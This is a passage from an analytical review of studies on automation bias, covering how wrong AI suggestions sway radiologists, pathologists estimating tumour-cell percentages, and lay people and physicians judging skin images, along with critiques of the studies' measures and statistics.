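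Some radiologists who seemed to follow the AI may have chosen the same category by coincidence, because radiologists often differ by one category without any AI. In Cîrlig and colleagues' study, residents were exactly one category away from the experts in 42% of their unaided readings. Breast specialists would presumably do better, but any who would have chosen the neighbouring category without the AI still count as having followed it. Coincidence is a less likely explanation when a radiologist gave the correct category first and then changed it.

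With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the heatmaps always came in the third session, when the radiologists had already seen every case twice and had more experience of the system. The benefit was also smaller in the researchers' adjusted analysis, where the odds of following a wrong category shown first fell by 44%, compared with 62% in the raw counts. If the heatmaps came from the system's original output, an altered category could also have appeared beside a heatmap that didn't fit it. A system that had really misread the image might produce a heatmap that made its mistake look more convincing.

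AuntMinnieEurope's account reports results on categories and accuracy. A heatmap may have prompted a radiologist to look again at the edge of a lump and describe it correctly, or may only have made the system look unreliable.

### A fresh look at the image or more confidence

Cîrlig and colleagues had ten residents rate mammograms of 223 breasts without AI. At least four weeks later, the residents saw the images again with their earlier answers and the output of a commercial AI system, which marked suspicious areas and gave a level of suspicion. Whenever they changed the category or their confidence in it, they had to choose one of three reasons. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and only their confidence in another 325 (14.6%).

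| Reason | Category changed | Only confidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trust in the AI over the first judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

Only the first reason, an overlooked finding, refers to something in the image. It probably accounts for more than half of the category changes in which it could have applied. The AI had reported no findings in 79 of the 216 changes, so it had nothing to highlight in those. If residents used the options literally, the reports of an overlooked finding, also 79, accounted for 58% of the other 137 changes. A mark on an image may therefore often help residents notice something new, while agreement with the AI mostly reassures them.

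The form was less suited to explaining why a resident lowered a category. When the AI reported no findings, residents lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. A resident might have looked again at a lump and decided that its edge was smooth, but the only option for this was "other or unclear". The second reason also fits poorly when residents changed only their confidence, since they had not preferred the AI's judgement to their own. Many who chose it probably meant that the AI had agreed with them.

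A second reader's agreement justifies more confidence if that reader is accurate and doesn't make the same mistakes. The AI had analysed only the ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. A system with less information can still be right, but it can also make the same mistake as a resident and so make the resident surer of it, an effect called *false confirmation*. The residents often disagreed with the experts, so this could have happened in many cases, but the results don't separate confidence gains for correct ratings from those for incorrect ones. Some of the increase in confidence may have nothing to do with AI, since the residents were seeing the images for a second time and no group repeated the reading without it.

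An "overlooked finding" might not be real. In Norman and colleagues' study, radiologists reported more features on normal X-rays when the history led them to expect disease. Similarly, a resident could accept ordinary tissue as abnormal because the AI had marked it, and sincerely report having missed it before. Of the 216 category changes, 131 moved closer to the experts' category and 80 moved further away. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's output, and the residents did not list features, so nobody can tell how many of the 80 changes began with a false finding. To find out, researchers would need the residents' descriptions of the marked area from before and after they saw the mark.

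AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 eye-tracking experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then with a commercial AI system six weeks later. On the 14 cases in which the system missed a cancer, median sensitivity (the share of cancers the readers caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as if the AI had labelled the case normal.

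On these cases, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why detections fell by almost half, although an average over the whole mammogram could hide a larger change near the cancer. AuntMinnie also reports slightly shorter fixations on the missed cancers, but *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract apparently from the same study, reports them for false alarms instead.

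Readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it on normal mammograms that the system had wrongly marked. Specificity, the share of normal cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% on these cases. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did when the system displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. Readers' own marks are closer to a record of features than a category is, but they don't show what the reader thought was there.

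### When the findings are already described

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents received written descriptions of breast images. ChatGPT, a language model, wrote the 15 fictional cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an estimated risk of cancer and a short interpretation, both supposedly from AI. The study used a crossed design. The right and wrong estimates for a case differed by 33 to 80 percentage points.

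Residents chose the right plan, such as a biopsy or routine screening, 84.0% of the time when the AI's estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. They chose the right BI-RADS group 72.7% and 62.0% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Because the text supplied the features, the wrong estimates must have changed how residents weighed them or led residents to defer to the AI. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees stay independent when recognising features but not when deciding what to do. The experiment didn't test the first part of that claim, because it didn't ask anyone to recognise a feature.

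They support the second half with the finding that residents chose the plan that fitted the AI's mistake in 19.4% of the responses where the AI's estimate was wrong but the resident's category was right. By contrast, they report that a wrong category came with the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. This second figure doesn't fit the study's totals. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents gave 93 right categories and 101 right plans in 150 responses. If 18 of the 93 right categories came with a wrong plan, at most 75 responses had both right, so at least 26 (17%) had a wrong category and a right plan.

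Even when the AI was right, the category and plan did not always match. On malignant cases where the AI's estimate was correct, early-stage residents chose the correct plan 92% of the time but the correct category only 44% of the time. This shows that a correct category in a report does not guarantee that the recommendation follows from it.

### Whether experience protects readers

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports no overall shift among very experienced readers. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on 20 scans of the brain's arteries. They read each scan with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans contained a false mark. These were mistakes that the system had actually made, mostly on looping vessels or on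 harmless widenings where a small artery branches off. With AI, readers had to examine the marks before the original images.

The table compares the least and most experienced groups in three studies.

| Study | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | Followed a wrong category shown first | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Right plan, with right and then wrong estimates | 77.3%, 45.3% | 90.7%, 89.3% |
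| Kim and colleagues | Certain that the falsely marked spot was not an aneurysm, without and then with the mark | 63.3%, 23.3% | 63.3%, 63.3% |

Experience helped in all three studies, as it did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but some of the groups were tiny. Pesapane and colleagues had two radiologists at each level, and the difference in their row is 25 readings against 18, each out of 60. Kim and colleagues had three at each level, who together gave 30 ratings of false marks. Among the very experienced, 19 of the 30 ratings were "certainly not present" both with and without AI. Individual ratings could still have changed in both directions, and three people are too few to establish that specialists are immune to the AI's errors.

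The comparisons also differ. Kim and colleagues compared a wrong mark with no mark, while Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so some of the 37-point gap among their very experienced radiologists may be help that the wrong suggestions failed to give. The kind of label may matter as well. A mark directs the reader to one spot, and a neuroradiologist who has seen hundreds of looping vessels can check whether this is another. A BI-RADS category sums up a whole breast and is harder to check against any one spot. (Dratsch and colleagues' pretend system did also display a heatmap, which readers could turn off.)

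Studies define "experienced" differently. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' advanced residents were in their fourth or fifth year of training and hardly changed their answers. Dratsch and colleagues' moderately experienced radiologists had an average of 5.4 years' experience, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), yet they rated only a quarter of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that the residents worked from written descriptions. Scoring in the residents' study was also more lenient, because it grouped category 1 with 2 and 4 with 5.

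Kim and colleagues recorded ratings, recommendations and reading times, but no features. All three groups read faster with AI, including the very experienced, so less time with the images can't by itself explain why the inexperienced readers changed their ratings. The inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 spots when the AI had falsely marked them, and for 9 when the marks were absent. Two of the more experienced readers said they would feel compelled to follow up a spot marked by the AI, for fear of legal consequences, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Such a radiologist could correctly describe a looping vessel and still recommend the scan.

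## Pathologists estimating tumour cells with wrong AI advice

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. They usually do this by eye, on a thin stained slice, because counting every cell would take too long. Because the estimate is a percentage, a pathologist can move it part of the way towards an AI system's answer, whereas a radiologist can only keep or change a BI-RADS category.

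Laboratories need an estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample when they test the tumour's DNA for mutations that help doctors choose a drug. If the sample contains too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation, and a pathologist who overestimated the share gives the doctor too much confidence in the negative result. An underestimate can lead to an unnecessary second biopsy, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*.

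*Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology* (Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues, 2019) reports the recommendations of ten experienced pathologists from ten countries. They recommend estimating the tumour's share of cell nuclei, not of area, because a large tumour cell and a small immune cell contain similar amounts of DNA. Suppose an image shows 30 tumour cells and 70 other cells, and each tumour cell is three times as large in area as each other cell. The tumour cells then make up 30% of the cells but 56% of the area covered by cells. Rice reports in the magazine *CAP Today* that 28% of 57 laboratories were using area.

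Pathologists' estimates vary widely even without advice. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), nine pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 47 slides of lung tumours, using categories that were mostly ten percentage points wide. The lowest and highest estimates for a slide were 6.3 categories apart on average. The researchers took 20% tumour cells as the minimum for a molecular test. On slides below that minimum, the pathologists wrongly judged the share sufficient in 27 of 72 estimates (38%).

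### Measuring the pull of advice

The weight of advice, (final − initial) / (advice − initial), measures this partial movement. A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 45% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

The weight doesn't depend on the true percentage. The move from 30% to 45% reduces the pathologist's error from 20 points to 5 if the truth is 50%, but increases it from 5 points to 20 if the truth is 25%. Researchers therefore need a separate count of tumour cells to know whether the pathologist was right to follow the advice.

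The formula also breaks down when the advice is very close to the first estimate. A pathologist who starts at 30%, sees 32% and answers 36% gets a weight of 3, and if the advice had been 30% there would be no weight at all. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also use a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars keep only the size of each difference, so this version loses the direction of the change. A pathologist who starts at 30%, sees AI advice of 60% and drops to 20% has moved away from the advice but still gets a reliance of 0.2.

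### The same 20 images with and without AI

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported how often wrong advice overturned correct estimates in an online experiment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analyses the same experiment further. The participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience.

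The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast and bowel cancer, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The AI displayed a percentage, an example of a cell it had classified as tumour and one it had classified as normal, and coloured dots, which participants could hide, on the cells it had detected. The researchers used a working system and didn't alter its output. It was very accurate on about half the images and made large errors on the rest, because most came from collections other than the one used to train it.

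On images without a time limit, the pathologists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with AI advice. To find automation bias despite this improvement, Rosbach and colleagues classified each estimate as correct or wrong. One method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so they called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They counted a case as automation bias if the pathologist's first estimate was correct but the AI and the pathologist's second estimate were both wrong.

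Wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct first estimate in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, correct advice led a participant to correct a wrong first estimate. The difference between these two counts could easily be chance, and the estimates became more accurate on average. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including many in which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong. The rate must be higher among the estimates where wrong advice could have overturned a correct decision.

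Anchoring, by contrast, concerns how far the number moved, whether or not it crossed 25%. Two invented cases illustrate the difference:

| True value | First estimate | AI | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Counted as automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 20% | 24% | 0.43 | Yes |
| 70% | 68% | 40% | 42% | 0.93 | No |

In the second case, the pathologist moves almost all the way to the AI's very bad estimate, but the sample still has enough tumour cells for the test. The two measures therefore distinguish a wrong decision from a changed estimate, though the same bias towards the AI's advice could cause both.

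To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model in which the final estimate is a mixture of the participant's first estimate and the AI's. They also fitted the model separately to cases where the AI's advice was better than the participant's first estimate and cases where it was worse.

| Estimates included | Weight of first estimate | Weight of AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
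| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, though family doctors who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk moved 54%. Compared with these figures, an influence of 0.44 is moderate.

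It may also be an overestimate, because nobody made a second set of estimates without AI. Suppose an image contains 60% tumour cells, and a pathologist guesses 40% the first time and 50% two weeks later because such guesses vary. If the AI happens to display 60%, the pathologist will appear to have given it a weight of 0.5, even if they never looked at it. The statistical model has the same problem. Good advice and a fresh estimate both tend to be close to the truth, so they will resemble each other even when the advice has no influence.

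This also makes the difference between 0.74 and 0.30 harder to interpret. Participants may have recognised poor advice and discounted it, but when their first estimate was far from the truth, a second attempt would often have moved towards the truth, and so towards the better advice, even without the AI. The 0.30 is stronger evidence that the advice influenced participants, because those who moved towards the AI in those cases usually gave up a better estimate.

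*Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction* (Frei, Oberson and colleagues, 2023) provides a clearer example with more people. During an online seminar, 69 pathologists in Switzerland estimated the share of tumour cells in ten images of bowel cancer. They then saw the images again with an AI percentage and coloured dots. On one image, the true value was 73% and the AI displayed 65%. The pathologists' average fell from 75.8% to 69.1%, which was 62% of the way to the AI's figure and slightly further from the true value than before. Chance variation should largely cancel out across 69 people, and a more careful second look wouldn't normally move the average away from the true value.

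On the same image, the spread of the estimates (their standard deviation) fell from 10.2 to 6.1 points. The typical pathologist ended closer to the truth, mostly because extreme estimates became rarer, even though the average estimate became less accurate. But someone who saw only the second set of estimates could mistake the agreement for independent support, when much of it came from the AI.

### Experience, confidence and time pressure

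More experienced participants in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each level of a four-level experience scale, which ran from under five years to over 15, so the statistical model predicts a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups. However, only two participants had less than five years' experience, and Frei and colleagues found no significant difference between experience groups in how much the AI changed pathologists' estimates.

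Participants relied slightly less on the AI when they were more confident in their first estimate (0.03 less for each point on a five-point scale), but more when they were more confident in their second (0.08 more per point). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people may depend more on the AI because they find its support reassuring. But participants rated their confidence in the second estimate after giving it, so they may equally have felt surer because it was close to the AI's.

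The time limit applied to half the images in each round. A bar counted down ten seconds, and the image blurred after three quarters of that time. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended. Without AI, the limit raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With AI, the error was 11.7 points without the limit and 12.2 with it, a difference that wasn't significant.

Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. Some of this rise may again be ordinary variation, because hurried first estimates were less accurate and any later change to them counts as reliance, whatever caused it.

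Wrong advice overturned correct decisions in 19 cases with the time limit and 19 without. In those cases, Rosbach and colleagues report an average error of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without, and reliance of 0.65 and 0.58. They conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. However, they didn't test these differences for significance, and the errors varied so much (standard deviations of 21 and 17 points) that a gap of eight points between two groups of 19 could well be chance.

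### When the AI repeats the pathologist's mistake

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had already used the same experiment to look for false confirmation, where the AI reinforces a pathologist's own mistake. They expected participants to accept wrong advice more readily, give it more weight and be more confident in the result if their own first estimate was wrong in a similar way. They also expected time pressure to make participants accept such advice even more readily.

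The first step of the analysis used 216 cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than five points. In these cases, each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's went with an extra 0.61 points between the AI's estimate and the final one (the slope of the fitted line).

That result doesn't require any preference for agreeable advice. Consider a pathologist who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI. If the AI is 10 points away, the final estimate will be 6.1 points from it, and if the AI is 30 points away, 18.3 points. The slope is exactly 0.61, although the pathologist treats all advice alike. Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could produce their result, so they added a second step. (The formulas in the paper should give a negative slope, so the researchers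 presumably reversed one of the distances.)

In the second step, they compared the weight of advice that was close to a wrong first estimate (within 15 percentage points) with the weight of advice that was further away.

| Advice | Cases | Weight of first estimate | Weight of AI | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, with the same kind of error | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
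| More than 15 points away | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants gave more weight to advice that matched their own mistakes. The pattern is consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. The standard error of the 0.60 is 0.17, as large as the difference between the two AI weights. The model also separates the two influences poorly when the pathologist's first estimate is close to the AI's. If a pathologist first says 50%, the AI displays 55% and the final answer is 54%, a small random change in the final answer greatly alters the apparent weight.

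The researchers also selected the two sets of cases differently. They kept cases with close advice only if the final estimate still erred in the original direction, but didn't apply this rule to the other cases. They therefore excluded some participants who had resisted the false confirmation.

The difference in confidence is easier to interpret because it doesn't require working out how much of a number came from each of two sources. Participants were wrong in both sets of cases but felt surer when the AI was close to their own mistake. But the analysis doesn't compare this confidence with how sure they had been of their first estimates, so they may have found some images easier to judge from the start, even though they judged them wrongly.

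Under time pressure, the slope from the first step fell from 0.65 to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues had predicted a stronger link, and suggest that hurried participants followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them, so that automation bias overshadowed confirmation bias. A simpler explanation is that participants gave all advice the same weight, and that this weight increased under time pressure. Slopes of 0.65 and 0.56 would then correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44. This would be the same increase in reliance that the researchers found elsewhere, and wouldn't be evidence about confirmation bias.

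A crossed design could test false confirmation more directly. Suppose the true value is 40% and a pathologist has said 60%. Researchers would randomly show the pathologist an AI estimate of either 60% or 20%, which are equally wrong. Another group would estimate again without AI. If the pathologists who see 60% become more confident and correct their mistakes less often than those who estimate again alone, the AI's agreement must be responsible.

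### The cells behind the percentage

None of these measurements shows how a pathologist would explain the new number. The pathologist who moves from 30% to 45% after seeing the AI's 60% might be looking at an image of 200 cells, of which 60 are clearly tumour cells, 80 clearly aren't, and 60 are doubtful. The first estimate of 30% includes only the clear tumour cells, while the AI's 60% also includes all the doubtful ones.

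The pathologist's weight of advice is 0.5 if they move to 45%, however they reach that figure. They could look again and count half of the doubtful cells as tumour. If asked for reasons, they might then cite large, irregular nuclei in cells they had previously called inflamed or damaged. They could also leave every cell as it was and average their estimate with the AI's, but then they would have no new features to justify the new number.

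A pathologist may also change how they make the estimate. Someone who had judged the tumour by its area might see a lower AI percentage, remember to count nuclei instead, and lower the estimate without reclassifying any cells. That would be a good reason to revise the estimate, even if the AI's exact number was wrong.

The coloured dots make it more plausible that advice affects how pathologists judge features, because each dot effectively labels one cell. A wrong dot could lead a pathologist to accept a doubtful cell as tumour, or let them catch the AI's mistake. Both teams displayed the dots and recorded percentages and confidence, but they didn't record which dots the pathologists accepted.

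AI advice may influence pathologists even when they rate it as unhelpful. In 32 of Frei and colleagues' assessments, pathologists rated the AI as unhelpful, but they had changed their estimates in 23 of these. Some of the changes may have been ordinary variation, but as a group the changed estimates moved closer to the truth.

The same gap appears when pathologists give a diagnosis instead of a number. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists read 115 biopsy slides from the larynx with and without AI, in random order. The pathologists classified each slide as normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal cells that may become cancer), or invasive cancer. AI raised the share of cancers they found from 83% to 89%. But in 19 readings, the pathologist and the AI both missed a cancer,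 and in five of these the same pathologist found the cancer when reading without AI.

One of the missed cancers lay beneath a normal-looking surface. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues recorded only the diagnosis, so their results can't show whether a pathologist who called that slide benign had overlooked the invading cells. They also describe a cancer that the AI labelled "low-grade dysplasia". A head and neck specialist rejected that label but chose "high-grade dysplasia", one step short of the right answer. The AI's advice could have partly swayed the specialist, as it did pathologists estimating percentages, and a researcher who counted only complete agreement with the AI would miss that effect.

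To link pathologists' estimates to the features they see, researchers could mark a sample of cells in each image and ask pathologists to classify them before and after seeing the AI's percentage, without any dots. If wrong advice changed how they classified doubtful cells but not clear ones, it would have affected how they judged the features, much as the false histories did in the bronchiolitis study. If only their estimates changed, the pathologists would have changed their answer without changing their view of the marked cells.

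## Wrong AI diagnoses that come with reasons

Many AI systems display an explanation with their diagnosis. Developers hope that clinicians will recognise a wrong diagnosis more easily when they can see its poor reasons, but an explanation can also point to features that make a wrong diagnosis easier to defend. Suppose an AI system labels the X-ray of the breathless seventy-year-old woman "pneumonia" when she has heart failure. If the explanation is "dense patch in the left upper lung", where the lung is clear, her doctor has good reason to doubt the label. But if the explanation is "hazy patch low in the right lung", the doctor will find the patch and may take it as confirmation.

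### How AI systems produce their reasons

A box or heatmap marks part of the patient's own image. Grad-CAM, a common method for making heatmaps, uses the visual patterns that a neural network has learned to detect:

heat at a location = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

In this formula, a₁ is how strongly the first pattern appears at that location, and w₁ is how much the score for the displayed label rises when the pattern gets stronger. The formula replaces negative totals with zero, so a region that lowers the label's score stays blank. A heatmap for "pneumonia" could colour the hazy patch and leave the woman's heart blank, even if the heart had lowered the pneumonia score.

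Other systems display similar past images. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a network converted each skin image into a list of numbers. The system then displayed three training images that had similar lists and the same label as its prediction. If it misclassified an ordinary mole as a melanoma, the user would see three similar melanomas and no ordinary moles, even if some looked just as similar.

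Written reasons can be equally one-sided. Xu and colleagues used one AI model to diagnose each image, then passed the diagnosis, right or wrong, to GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. They asked GPT-4V to explain the diagnosis and list only criteria it was certain of, but did not ask it whether the diagnosis was correct.

All these methods produce evidence for the displayed label. Clinicians can use them to detect a mistake only if the best evidence for a wrong label looks weak.

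### Boxes, heatmaps and typical examples

HealthDay (2023) describes an experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed clinicians nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, to measure their normal accuracy, and six with AI predictions. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), the clinicians worked at hospitals in 13 states, and the researchers randomized whether the predictions came with explanations.

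Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) describes a study in which researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. It reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, a drop that explanations did not reduce.

The flaws in the AI's explanations should have been easy to spot. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Perhaps clinicians didn't understand what the highlighting meant. A coloured area over the spine shows only where the model found something useful, so the clinician has to work out that the model was using thin bones as a sign of age.

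Another experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation among 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists. Some saw boxes around the relevant parts of the patient's X-ray, which researchers call a *local* explanation. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the system had found the two images similar. This is a *global* explanation because it describes how the system works in general. The physicians read the eight X-rays from Gaube and colleagues' experiment, and two, again chosen at random, came with wrong advice.

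| Explanation | Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | Correct diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the patient's X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray of the disease | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped more when the advice was right. The small difference with wrong advice could easily be due to chance, especially since each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. Physicians spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with boxes, and they sided with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. Every physician received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

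### True reasons for a wrong diagnosis

An explanation can be factually correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, so Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) measured the two separately. Three radiologists judged whether the AI's advice about each chest X-ray was correct and rated from 1 to 7 how much of the information in each explanation was correct. The researchers then divided the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, which gives four combinations of advice and explanation. The examples here, about the woman with heart failure, are invented.

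| AI's advice | Explanation | Example | Kayser and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Mostly correct | "Heart failure: fluid blunts the right corner" | Convincing |
| Right | Mostly incorrect | "Heart failure: large pool of fluid on the left" | Confusing |
| Wrong | Mostly correct | "Pneumonia: hazy patch low in the right lung" | Misleading |
| Wrong | Mostly incorrect | "Pneumonia: dense patch in the left upper lung" | Revealing |

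The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but mostly weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with advice from an AI: 20 with the advice alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

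Across all the images, the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The largest effect occurred when a wrong diagnosis came with a comparatively correct text, which led participants to agree with the diagnosis about 10 points more often than they did without an explanation.

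Adding a heatmap reduced this over-reliance. When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with text and a heatmap than with no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. These differences are modest, and several were only just statistically significant before correction for the number of comparisons. The results are also averages from a statistical model, because the right and wrong advice was given for different images.

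The heatmap may have helped because it and the text cover different steps in a diagnosis. The radiologists in Kaufman and Kirsh's study pointed to a region, named a finding there and then inferred a disease. A heatmap shows only the region, while text gives the finding and the disease, often with a rough location. With both, the doctor can check whether the coloured region contains what the text describes, but with text alone, the doctor may be satisfied by something hazy anywhere in the lower lung.

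Kayser and colleagues used sentences from real radiology reports to train their system to write explanations, and it wrote each one to fit the diagnosis it had already made. Even when the diagnosis was wrong, participants therefore read an explanation that sounded like a competent colleague's. They liked the text explanations, ranking them highest of the four displays and heatmaps lowest. They also estimated that the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate.

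A smaller survey also suggests that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students about eight kinds of explanation, each with one right and one wrong AI diagnosis. Participants preferred a box with a written report, but even then 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. Across all eight kinds of explanation, half the participants trusted the false diagnoses.

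One of the sample displays in that survey is labelled "atelectasis", a partial collapse of the lung, but its report describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. A careful reader could notice the mismatch without looking at the X-ray. When a system writes its reasons to fit its diagnosis, the two will rarely conflict so openly, so the reader has to compare the reasons with the image.

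### Skin images shown to lay people and physicians

The largest of these experiments compared laypeople with doctors. Xu and colleagues recruited 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the AI's label and confidence either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or written reasons. They also randomized whether participants answered before or after seeing the AI's output.

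The lay participants read a short guide to melanoma and then judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because participants mistook fewer moles for melanomas. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
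|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons seem to have made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Neither the extra benefit nor the extra harm was statistically significant on its own. But the gap between the two columns was significantly wider with written reasons than with the label alone, by 11.3 points (p = 0.03).

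The more persuasive display still gave the better overall result because the AI was usually right. If its error rate is e and the effects in the table stay the same,

change with written reasons = 13.4 − 34.5e

change with the label alone = 8.6 − 23.2e

People are more accurate with written reasons than with the other display until the AI is wrong on about 42% of images. By that point, either display makes them less accurate than they were without AI. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, but a missed melanoma is usually much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

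Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's explanations seldom invented features and mostly cited real but ambiguous ones. For an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had labelled "melanoma", GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. A lay person who checked would have seen that the mole was uneven, but wouldn't have known how much unevenness is normal. In Kayser and colleagues' terms, this is a misleading explanation.

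The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, which showed conditions such as eczema, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. On average, the AI was right on 9.5 of the 12. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall, by about 26 when they saw the label alone and by 18 when they saw written reasons. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference between seeing the label alone and seeing written reasons was not significant (p = 0.27).

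Wrong AI diagnoses had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians rely on their training and resist the AI's mistakes. That may be true, but the physicians' accuracy could not have fallen far. If they got 11.5% of the images right without the AI, copying its wrong diagnosis every time would lower their accuracy by only 11.5 points, compared with about 70 points for the lay participants. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

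The physicians' confidence is better evidence that they examined the written reasons critically. With these reasons, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This link was stronger with written reasons than with other displays, even when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, however, written reasons weakened the link when the AI was wrong.

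Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The researchers classified a larger share of students than physicians as "deferential", meaning that they answered correctly only on images where the AI was right. The difference was about 7 percentage points after statistical adjustment (p = 0.04).

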